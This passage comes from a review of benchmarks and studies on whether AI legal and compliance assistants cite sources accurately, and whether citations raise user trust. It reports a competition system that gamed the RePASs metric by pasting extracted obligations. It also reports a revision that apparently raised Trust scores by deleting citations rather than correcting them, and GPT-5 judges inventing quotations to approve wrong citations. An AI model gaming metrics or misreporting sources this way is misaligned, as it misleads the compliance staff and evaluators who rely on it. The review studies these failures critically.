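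RefWalk's citation scores were lower than plain retrieval's in both of these settings, 76% and 67%, because it cites cautiously and leaves out some relevant articles. Ju and Lee defend this caution by arguing that "a missed citation merely results in an incomplete answer", whereas a false one is dangerous. Their argument holds for background provisions but not for exceptions. In one of their examples, RefWalk cited two of the five listed articles. If one of the missing three had contained an exemption, the answer would have been wrong, as with the encrypted laptop.

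### ObliQA and the financial-services study

Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, built ObliQA, a data set of questions about financial rules, from 40 documents of the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), an international financial centre with its own regulator. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from the passages, and an automatic filter left 27,869. ADGM's experts reviewed 991 of them and judged them all realistic. Of the 1,847 passages attached to these questions, the experts judged 87% relevant and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer.

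Keyword search put 76% of the right passages in its top ten, and the best of five neural search models reached just under 80%. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote answers from the retrieved passages, and the researchers scored them with a measure of their own, RePASs:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E is the probability that some sentence in the retrieved passages supports a given sentence of the answer, averaged over all the answer's sentences. C is the same average for contradiction. O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. Small language models estimate all three, as the next section explains. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.47 and covered about a fifth of the obligations. Answers by ADGM's experts scored 0.81.

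On this measure, an answer that supports nothing, contradicts nothing and covers nothing gets 0.33, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.47 is only 0.14 above the score for an empty answer. The measure also found more contradiction in the experts' answers (0.33) than in GPT-4 Turbo's (0.13), which is hard to believe. It compares the answer with the passages the search returned, so a list of obligations copied from those passages would score well whether or not it answered the question. If the search returned Article 33, a faithful summary of it would also score well, even as a reply to a question about informing customers. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024) reports that the organisers of a later competition used the same measure to grade entrants' answers to 446 hidden questions.

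In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) examined how well small models running on a firm's own hardware could answer compliance questions, since many firms cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider. They first found that ObliQA's training and test questions drew on the same documents, which inflates the scores of any system that learns from the training set. They therefore redivided the data, with no document in both sets, which means their figures are not comparable with the 2024 ones.

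The study's search system started with LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text, whose top ten results included only 26% of the right passages. Training it to recognise whether a passage supports a statement raised this to 50%. Training it to tell the right passage from others on similar subjects raised it to 73%, and adding keyword search raised it to 77%. Keyword search alone reached 68%, and the best general-purpose model reached 76%. These figures are the most reliable part of the study because they come from 3,191 questions and count passages directly.

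For the answers, the researchers tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 150 questions and scored them with RePASs, with no human graders. They then gave two of the models the same questions without any passages at all:

| Model | Passages given to the model | Support (E) | Contradiction (C) | Obligations covered (O) | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.668 |
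| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.657 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.673 |
| Teuken-7B | None | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.662 |

The overall scores are almost the same, but when Deußer and colleagues read the answers written without passages, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Vague statements are hard to contradict, and some sentence in a rulebook will nearly always support them. These runs covered only 132 and 89 questions, but the researchers saw a much larger difference in quality than in score.

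A version of DeepSeek-R1 got the highest RePASs score of any model on ObliQA, 0.735, even though its answers had the least support from the passages and contradicted them the most. It scored so high because it listed nearly every obligation in the passages. A vendor's RePASs score is therefore not evidence that its answers have good citations, or any citations at all.

Of the models given additional training on questions about the ADGM rulebooks, three scored higher, but two of those three then did worse than before on Australian case law. A firm that answers to several regulators may have to repeat the training for each.

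### Canadian case law

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its 532 questions from real court decisions, imitating what members of the public and lawyers might ask about Canadian law, such as how to stop a former partner from coming back into the house. Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant cases with their usual tools, finding an average of six per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted answers from the passages they chose, and they corrected the drafts.

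The researchers tested 46 search set-ups. The best found 46% of the listed cases in its top ten, partly because the answer key was too short, unlike the one in RegOps-Bench, which was too long. Many different cases can support the same legal point, and the key listed only some of them. To measure the effect, the legal experts judged the cases that four of the best set-ups had returned for 30 questions. They accepted a good number that were not in the key, and scores that reward putting relevant cases near the top rose substantially. The share of relevant cases found still fell for most set-ups, presumably because each now also had to find the cases that the others had returned.

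Zhao and colleagues had expected this checking to take less time than the original research, but it took longer, more than an hour per question. The experts had to judge results from several systems at once, so a lawyer checking one answer would need less time. Even so, the finding is a reason not to expect much checking from busy readers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each answer into claims and judged whether the documents supported them. Between 23% and 29% of the claims had no support in the retrieved documents. When the researchers supplied the documents the experts had chosen, the share fell only to between 20% and 25%. The verdicts of two other judge models correlated moderately to strongly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.68 and 0.73).

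The researchers then read 25 unsupported claims from each of two set-ups. About 60% of the claims from one set-up were harmless, mostly introductory or summarising remarks that the judge had marked down, compared with about 42% from the other. Applying these shares to each set-up's rate of unsupported claims suggests that 9% to 12% of all claims were real errors, a little above the researchers' rough lower bound of 8%. With only 25 claims from each, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

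Some of these errors would matter a great deal in compliance. One answer turned "must do so if requested" into "must do so". Another cited a decision on legal privilege for the opposite of what it held, and a third attributed a British Columbia judgment to the Yukon courts, apparently to fit the question. The overall rate may also miss some bad citations, because a claim counted as supported if any of the documents backed it, so a correct claim that cited the wrong case could pass.

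### Chinese legal reports

LegalCiteTrust is the only one of these benchmarks that grades every citation in an answer. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, gave seven systems 72 research tasks in Chinese law, each with a list of subtopics, and asked for a full report. The systems were three general models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.6 Plus), two research agents that search in several steps (Deli's and Qwen's), and two legal products (Deli LegalAI and Farui). Each citation receives three scores:

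| Score | What it measures | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the law and article, or the case, can be found | Found and, for a law, in force | A law that has expired or is not yet in force | Not found |
| Fidelity | Whether the report describes the source correctly | Correct, or a minor omission | A key condition missing, or a loose paraphrase | Conflicts with the source, or irrelevant to it |
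| Applicability | Whether the source supports the claim beside it | Supports it | Supports part of it, or the claim goes further than the source | Contradicts it, or irrelevant |

The three scores are multiplied together, so a zero on any of them gives the citation a zero. A citation that refers to a current law but omits a key condition and supports only part of the claim gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A report's Trust score is the average over its citations. The half mark for expired laws is unusual, since the other benchmarks in this section do not check whether a cited rule is still in force.

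A database lookup checked whether each law existed, and a language model judged whether the law was described accurately and whether it supported the claim. One legal expert reviewed 837 of the judgments and agreed with about 90%. For laws, agreement was 88% on description and 86% on support, so small differences between systems mean little.

| System | Citations per report | Trust | Average existence score of cited laws |
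|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 5 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Deli research agent | 11 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Deli LegalAI | 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Qwen research agent | 19 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Systems that cited more tended to have lower Trust scores. Citing less is not necessarily better, because it leaves more claims without any authority. The Trust score can also be misleading by itself. Farui ranked first on Trust even though the laws it cited had by far the worst existence score, probably because the benchmark gives a report with no citations a perfect 1.0 and counts every report equally. Farui's reports also covered only about 40% of the required content.

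Li and colleagues describe an error that would be very hard for a reader to notice. Qwen's research agent cited a real appeal judgment to support the view that a clause in a family agreement was a gift. That view does appear in the judgment, but as one party's argument, which the court rejected.

The researchers also tested whether a system could repair its own citations. They took reports that Qwen3.6 Plus had written using search tools for laws and cases, and had a language model revise them in two ways. In one version, they told the model only which sources the checker had failed to find. In the other, they gave it all three scores with the reasons.

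| Version | Trust | Law citations | Case citations | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.74 | 849 | 146 | 0.49 |
| Revised for existence only | 0.81 | 751 | 104 | 0.45 |
| Revised with all three scores | 0.89 | 748 | 74 | 0.42 |

The full revision raised Trust by 0.15 and cut the number of citations by 173, or 17%. Half of the case citations disappeared. Multiplying the number of citations by the Trust score gives about 740 before the revision and 730 after. By this rough calculation, the model could have achieved the whole improvement in Trust by deleting bad citations, without correcting any.

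Deleting a bad citation is useful if the claim it supports is deleted too. If the claim stays, the reader loses a way to discover that it is wrong, as may have happened with the overruled cases in Westlaw's answers. The revised reports covered about as much of the required content as before but supported it with less authority, so some claims probably stayed. The gain may also be overstated, because the researchers graded the revised reports with the same kind of checker whose findings had guided the revision.

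### Newer models

The published scores for RegOps-Bench cover models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, those for CanLegalRAGBench cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small models, and those for LegalCiteTrust cover GPT-5 and its contemporaries. Google and OpenAI have since released newer generations. Researchers have since run ObliQA on models newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but the financial-services study deliberately used five small models, so its results do not show how well the strongest current models would handle the ADGM rulebooks.

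Newer models would probably raise all of these scores, but perhaps not by much where the search fails. On the Korean rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro cited no better than the much smaller Qwen model when both worked from the same kind of search results. A model that can run its own searches and follow references until it has the whole set of rules might do better. LegalCiteTrust tested extra search tools on Qwen3.6 Plus. Case search raised the number of case citations from 2 to 146 and gave the reports more legal authority, but Trust fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

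## Methods for checking whether a cited source supports a claim

Several scores in the previous section came from a checker, a program or model that judges whether a cited source supports a claim. A company could also run a checker on its assistant's answers before anyone acts on them. A checker's recall is the share of bad citations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good citations it flags. Both rates are needed to evaluate a checker, since one that flagged every citation would have perfect recall but be useless.

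The easiest checks require only a list of documents, while the hardest require judging what a legal text means, which lawyers sometimes disagree about.

### Database lookup

A lookup shows whether the cited source exists. US case citations give the parties' names and the volume, series of law reports and page, so a lookup can also catch a real reference attached to the wrong case. In one Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* under the reference for a New York decision called *Dolberry*.

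Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected errors like this from court filings and based a test, LePhantomCite, on them. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 summaries of court decisions that language models had written, and checked these by hand. The test contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad.

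The checkers in this test were agents, language models that choose their own next step. They could search the web and use CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, to look up citations and read the opinions. The table gives the recall of three agents for each kind of error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the Opus 4.8 model.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
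|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| The quotation differs by a word or two | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| The brief misdescribes the case | 83% | 60% | 66% |

Lookups work well on invented cases and mismatched names, as the first two rows show, but less well on real cases that the database lacks. CourtListener could not find about a tenth of the real citations in the original briefs, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Of the 132 such citations in the test, all of them correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. Claude Code did best because it searched for the case by its content, although it then left the reference number unchecked.

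Failing to find a cited source in a database shows that the source was invented only if the database is complete. Incomplete databases should be less of a problem in compliance work, because governments publish their legislation in official databases such as EUR-Lex and a company has a full list of its own policies.

### Validity and date

To catch outdated law, a checker needs a record of when and where each version of a rule was in force. CourtListener does not record whether later courts have overruled a decision. LePhantomCite contains no citations to outdated law, so even a perfect score on it would not show that an agent can spot them.

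For legislation, the check is mostly a comparison of dates. Li and colleagues, for example, gave half marks to citations of expired Chinese laws. The relevant version is usually the one in force when the event happened, not when the question was asked, so an employee who asks in March about something that happened in January may need the January text. A date check can also miss an amendment to another article that the cited one relies on, as with the Korean bonus cap.

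### Exact quotation match

When an answer quotes a source, a program can search the source for the quoted words. This takes little compute, and it is one of the few checks where a simple program can beat a language model. In LePhantomCite, the altered quotations differed from the originals by one or two synonyms, such as "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs". The weakest agent, built on the small Qwen3-8B model, caught 31% of them. A text search would catch all of them if it had the right text, but a fifth of the opinions the agents fetched had no usable text or no page numbers.

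A strict search also flags harmless differences. Some of the original briefs had "factchecking" where the opinion had "fact checking", so Liu and colleagues set aside a list of such cases as neither right nor wrong.

The bigger limitation is that the check works only on quotations, so an assistant can avoid it by paraphrasing. An accurate quotation can also mislead if it leaves out an exception, as with the Korean budget rule, or if it comes from a losing party's argument, like the one that Qwen's research agent mistook for the court's view.

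*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) gives figures on this last kind of mistake. The researchers built models to detect which article of law a French court had relied on without citing it, and examined the models' 66 false matches. In 37 of them, the passage contained the article's language but the court had not applied it, often because the words came from a party's claim or a contract clause. In another 28, the models found the right area of law but the wrong rule, such as a neighbouring article. The Article 33 error is of this second kind.

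### Splitting an answer into claims

The remaining checks depend on knowing which claim each citation is meant to support. Assistants often put two or three claims into one sentence with a single citation at the end, so researchers first have a person or a language model split the answer into individual claims.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. For example, if an assistant writes that employers with more than 50 staff must keep certain records for five years, and the splitter drops "with more than 50 staff", a careful checker will flag a claim that the assistant never made. Language models also have trouble telling which words a citation covers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) first tried to create test cases by asking a model to alter only the claim attached to one citation, but gave up on the method because the model often changed text that belonged to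 other citations.

Once the answer is in pieces, two scores describe its citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them in an early study of AI search engines:

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a source

Citation precision = citations that support their claims / all citations

Suppose an answer makes five claims that need a source. Four of them have one citation each, and three of those citations support their claims. Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. If the assistant deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. This is why precision alone can flatter an assistant that cites very little. (Citation recall describes an answer, whereas a checker's recall describes the checker.)

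Neither score detects an omission. An answer that leaves out an exception altogether can score 100% on both.

In the 2023 study, people rated answers from four popular AI search engines. The answers were fluent and seemed useful but often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Systems whose answers people found more useful tended to have lower citation precision. The researchers suspected that some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which made their citations more accurate but their answers less helpful. The study covered only four systems, all general search engines, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Still, a company that chooses an assistant by asking staff which answers they find most useful could end up with less accurate citations.

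### Entailment models and RePASs

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. An entailment model is a small language model that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models use so little computing power that it is practical to compare every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources.

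RePASs, a score that Gokhan and colleagues designed for regulatory answers, uses three small models. The first, an entailment model, compares each answer sentence with every passage sentence and keeps the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction. Averaging these over the answer sentences gives the support score, E, and the contradiction score, C. The other two models are used for O, which measures how well the answer covers the obligations in the passages. A classifier trained on examples labelled by GPT-4 Turbo picks out the obligations, and a second entailment model counts each one as covered if the probability that some answer sentence entails it is above 0.7.

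For example, a system might write a two-sentence answer from passages that contain four obligations. If the sentences' highest entailment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, their average, E, is 0.7. If their highest contradiction probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the average, C, is 0.2. If the answer covers one of the four obligations, O is 0.25, and RePASs is (0.7 − 0.2 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or 0.58. A system that only pasted the four obligations into its answer would get a nearly perfect score, because E and O would be close to 1 and C close to 0.

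One team in the 2025 competition tried this. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* describes a system that used the metric's own classifier to extract the obligations, then strung them together as its answer. It scored 0.947, compared with the competition's figure of 0.859 for answers by human experts. Two other entries scored 0.97, and the team suspected that those entries had used similar tricks. When the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each obligation as a reply to the question, the score fell to 0.562, slightly below the organisers' baseline of 0.583. The underlying rules were the same, so much of the score depends on copying the regulator's wording.

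Comparing individual sentences can also miss an omitted exception when the rule and its exception are in different sentences. An answer that states only the rule matches the first sentence and doesn't strongly contradict the second. In case law, the comparison can instead penalize accurate answers. Deußer and colleagues found RePASs contradiction scores of 0.40 to 0.68 on Australian case law, against 0.13 to 0.37 on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, even though their search found the right passage more often for the Australian questions. They attribute this partly to judgments that set out arguments the court goes on to reject. An accurate summary of the ruling contradicts those arguments, which lowers the summary's score.

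Regulations suit entailment models better, since many provisions consist of a subject, a "must" and an object. But RePASs would need a redesign to check citations, because it doesn't account for which source the answer cites for which claim.

### Language models as judges

A larger language model can read a whole page or judgment and weigh the claim against all of it. The most detailed test of such judges on legal citations is Verma's. It begins with real citations from two collections, about 2,000 from US court opinions and several hundred from legal briefs, and assumes that the original authors cited correctly. Only citations that directly support a legal point count, so background references and notes on a case's history are out. A program then damages some of the citations in one of three ways:

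- It replaces the case with one from an unrelated document.
- It replaces the case with another that the same document cites. This was possible only for the court opinions.
- It keeps the case and changes the page number.

The judge receives the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation names no page. It must output whether the source supports the point and give a reason. Unlike the agents in LePhantomCite, it doesn't have to find the source. Verma tested fourteen configurations of thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running one model both with and without extended reasoning.

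Across all fourteen configurations, recall was between 93% and 100% for unrelated cases and between 74% and 93% for other cases from the same document. For wrong pages, it was between 37% and 61% in court opinions and between 52% and 83% in briefs. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Model | Opinions: unrelated case | Opinions: case from same document | Opinions: wrong page | Opinions: good citations flagged | Briefs: wrong page | Briefs: good citations flagged |
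|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in court opinions, largely because it flagged so many citations, including a third of the good ones. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did worse on wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall but also the fewest false alarms. Recall may be higher on briefs because their claims are narrower, as Verma suggests, but at most 145 of the collection's citations from briefs have page numbers, so differences of a few points on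 briefs mean little.

The judges' reasons are more worrying than the rates. One court opinion quotes an earlier decision for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". The program had changed the page number from 364 to 371, which is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a quotation that the page does not contain. In about two thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated the point. When the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of GPT-5's misses, so a plain text search would have caught them. A compliance officer who reads a checker's explanation instead of the source could become more confident in a bad citation.

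Verma then gave the judges stricter instructions to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the page and that this page, not just the case, supported the point. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more likely to reject any citation, without making them better at telling good citations from bad. That fits most of the models, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall on opinions rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

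A small extra experiment replaced the right case with a legally related one, a decision that the right case had criticised or had explained did not apply. Recall under the ordinary instructions was between 68% and 100%, which doesn't support Verma's suggestion that these replacements may be harder to catch than wrong pages. However, each set had at most 37 bad citations, too few to settle the question.

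Three legal analysts checked whether the damaged citations were really bad. Each labelled 23 citations per collection without seeing the expected answers, and they agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some damaged citations may still support the point by chance, and some of the originals may be poor. If so, the models' recall is slightly higher than measured, and some of their apparent false alarms are correct. The sample is too small to estimate the size of these errors.

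Verma's test covers only US case law, not statutes or regulations, and counts a citation as good even if a later court has overruled the case. In a regulation, the closest equivalent of a wrong page is a wrong paragraph of the right article. This error could be easier to catch, because an article is often short enough for the judge to read whole, or harder, because neighbouring paragraphs share so much vocabulary. The best available evidence on legislation comes from the judge that Li and colleagues used for Chinese laws. One expert agreed with it on nearly nine in ten of the laws reviewed.

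### What a checker does to 100 citations

Suppose an assistant's answers contain 100 citations, 10 of which name the wrong page, and a company checks them using GPT-5.4 with reasoning. If the model matches its 59.8% recall on court opinions, it will flag about 6 of the 10 bad citations. At its 13.1% false positive rate, it will also flag about 12 of the 90 good ones. Two thirds of its 18 flags will be false alarms, and about 4 bad citations will be among the 82 it passes.

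| Checker | Bad citations flagged | Good citations flagged | Bad citations among those it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 6 | 12 | 4 of 82 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter instructions | 7 | 18 | 3 of 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter instructions | 5 | 5 | 5 of 90 |

The first checker roughly halves the error rate among the citations it passes, from 10% to 5%, but a user who takes "passed" to mean "correct" will still be wrong about one time in twenty. Someone also has to read 18 sources to find 6 errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, they would read 10 sources to find 5 errors, which a busy department might well prefer.

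The results depend a lot on the kind and number of errors. If the 10 bad citations named unrelated cases, GPT-5.4 would flag nearly all of them, along with the same 12 good ones. If only 2 of the 100 had a wrong page, it would flag about 1 of them and 13 good ones. So as the assistant makes fewer citation errors, false alarms become a larger share of the flags. People who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them. A later section covers how people use such aids.

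The LePhantomCite agents had the same difficulty. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, the highest recall of any agent, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. It raised about 122 false flags for every 100 planted errors. Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right, and it raised about 20 false flags per 100 errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, and a larger share of the flags would be false in documents with fewer bad citations.

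Agents are also slow and sometimes unreliable. GPT-5 took 15 steps on average per excerpt, although half of the excerpts had at most two citations. Of the errors it missed, more than a third were ones it hadn't reached by the 30-step limit, and almost another third came from mistakes such as stopping early or returning its findings in the wrong format. The researchers warn that both problems would be worse on a full brief, which can contain more than 1,000 citations.

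The figures have also changed between versions of the study. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported GPT-5's recall as 82.8% overall but 18.2% for wrong pages, which they attributed to missing page numbers in free databases. The paper reports 52.8% for wrong pages. This large change for the same model is a reason to trust the ranking of error types more than any single number.

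### Expert reading

Researchers grade checkers against human experts, but experts don't always agree. In Verma's study, individual analysts matched the expected labels between 70% and 96% of the time. In the French study, the experts had disagreed on 45 of the 66 passages where the models produced a false match. Some of these passages may have no clear right answer because the law itself is unclear, and a checker could mark them as uncertain instead of forcing a yes or no.

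Experts check citations well when the question is narrow. A second expert reviewed 40 of the misdescribed cases in LePhantomCite and agreed with 95% of the labels. But reading takes time, as the experts in Zhao and colleagues' study found.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, describes a more basic limit. A model rule that New York judges may adopt requires people to "carefully review" court papers they prepared with AI. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, notes that reviewers can find errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misstated ruling, by checking the text against the source. Errors of omission, such as a missing binding decision, do not show in the text, so reviewers can find them only by redoing the research, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Williams also cites a New York judge who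 named the neglect of binding appeals court decisions as a major problem in AI-written filings.

This applies at least as strongly to compliance, where what's missing is often an exception, as in the answer about the encrypted laptop. A lawyer who knows the article would remember the exception but probably wouldn't need the assistant. Test questions with a list of required articles, like Ju and Lee's, can measure omissions in advance, but no such list exists for a new question from an employee.

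### Testing whether the system used the source

The checks described so far compare an answer with a source, so they can't show whether a citation is faithful. A claim the model wrote from its training can look the same as one it took from the source. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the system reads and see whether its output changes.

The planted-words test of Wallat and colleagues, which Khan and Bhuyan repeated, alters a passage that the model did not cite. The test shows more about how the model attaches citations than about where the claim came from. A model could take a rule from Article 34 and still move its citation to an altered Article 33. Van Dort and Heuss's work on internal signals comes closer to the mechanism but requires access to the model's internals.

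A company that runs its own assistant could use a simpler test. In a test copy of its documents, it changes a figure in one rule, say from 30 days to 40, and asks a question that depends on it. If the assistant answers 40 days and cites the rule, the source shaped the claim. If it answers 30 days and still cites the rule, the claim came from the model's training instead. The test works for numbers, dates and names of organizations. It is harder to apply to conditions and exceptions, and a pass on one rule doesn't guarantee a pass on the next.

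Deußer and colleagues trained three small models on 150 to 200 practice questions, each with a handful of passages. They left out the right passage for 30% of the questions to teach the models to say when the documents did not settle the matter. After training, all three models covered more obligations and contradicted the passages less. The researchers call this better answering rather than better grounding, because models that saw no passages had scored almost the same on RePASs. They did not test whether the answers changed when the passages did, so it is still unknown whether the training made the citations more faithful.

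## Experiments on whether citations raise trust when they are wrong

In spring 2024, two research teams tested whether people accept bad citations. They gave some participants good citations and others bad ones, then asked how much they trusted the answers. Both teams found that citations raise trust slightly, but they disagree on whether bad citations raise it as much as good ones.

### Nine Google summaries with and without links

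For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults through Prolific, a paid research platform. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers had saved the AI-written summaries that Google showed for nine queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines", and each participant read all nine summaries in random order. One group of 814 saw the summaries with every link removed, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. The remaining groups saw other versions of the page, such as one that coloured doubtful passages orange.

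After each summary, participants rated how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the bias score and averaged the five scores. They had told participants at the start that some information might be fictitious, which probably made people more careful than they would be at work.

Links raised the trust score by 0.091 points, the same change as if one rating in eleven had gone up by a single point. Willingness to share the summary with a friend rose by 0.121 points. In the main analysis, the chance of luck alone producing such results is below one in a thousand, but that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group labels 500 times, 3% of the shuffles produced a trust gap at least as large. The effect is probably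 real, but it is small and less certain than the main analysis suggests.

To test whether link quality affected trust, the researchers replaced one link with a bad one in three of the summaries that each person in the link group read, leaving the text unchanged. For five of the queries the new link was broken, and for two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad links, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

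Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid. Their data support this for a single broken link, though the margin of error allows for a penalty of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links added. The data provide very little evidence about irrelevant links, which work but lead to the wrong page, and which are the error most like the citation to Article 33 in the breach example. The estimated effect of irrelevant links is −0.009, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.14 and +0.12, a range wider than the benefit of having links.

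The researchers left two queries out of this comparison because Google's own citations for them were already bad. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's summary recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Everyone in the link group saw this summary with its original links. Inflation was one of only three queries on which links significantly raised trust, even though part of the answer was wrong and one of its sources was about the opposite problem. This is a single question, and the researchers did not design it as a test. The other excluded summary, which gave too narrow an age range for a vaccine booster, gained no significant trust from its links.

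The other two queries with a significant effect were about jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. Links made no significant difference on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A separate test confirmed that the effect on trust varied between queries, though the effect on sharing did not. The pattern is hard to explain. Entrenched opinions might account for the lack of effect on gun control, but police oversight is also divisive.

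Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. How often someone used AI made no significant difference, although about a third of the sample had never used an AI search engine. This is a reason to doubt that familiarity alone will stop people from trusting answers more when they include links.

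People with links also spent about six seconds longer on each page, where a typical visit lasted around 50 seconds, and made 0.33 more clicks per page, counting all clicks, including those on the rating buttons. Both differences were largest on the first few pages and then shrank. Even on the first page, where people took the most care, a bad link did not measurably lower trust. The links seem to have made people look harder without helping them spot the bad ones, though the first-page test had a wide margin of error.

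Highlighting doubtful passages in orange lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with plain summaries, a larger effect than the increase from links. A company that wants staff to be careful might benefit more from marking uncertain sentences than from improving how its citations look, but lower trust helps only if the right sentences are marked.

### Random links under people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people, also from Prolific, ask ten questions of their own choice. OpenAI's GPT-4 replied in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

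Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones taken from other participants' questions. For the other 110, a program sent the finished answer to Google and cited the top result or the top five. The researchers call these citations valid, but the model had not used the pages, and the study reports no check of whether the pages supported the answer. Wallat and colleagues would call such citations unfaithful by design. The experiment therefore compares links that are probably on topic with links that are almost certainly off topic.

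Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education, politics and similar factors, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but that the gain was 0.268 points smaller when the citations were random. The estimated gain from random citations over none was therefore about 0.13 points.

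The abstract says that the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the paper does not test this directly. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error on the 0.13 at about ±0.2, so random citations may have added a little trust or none.

Even that margin is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats about 3,040 ratings as independent. Some people rate everything highly, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of ten people. If a fifth of the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be about 1.7 times as wide. The effect of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would no longer be.

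Participants seldom looked at the citations. They hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown one.

People who checked the citations gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues took this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so checking is a sign of distrust. Their data also fit the reverse explanation, that people checked and were then disappointed. When people checked random citations, their ratings averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the average for answers with no citations.

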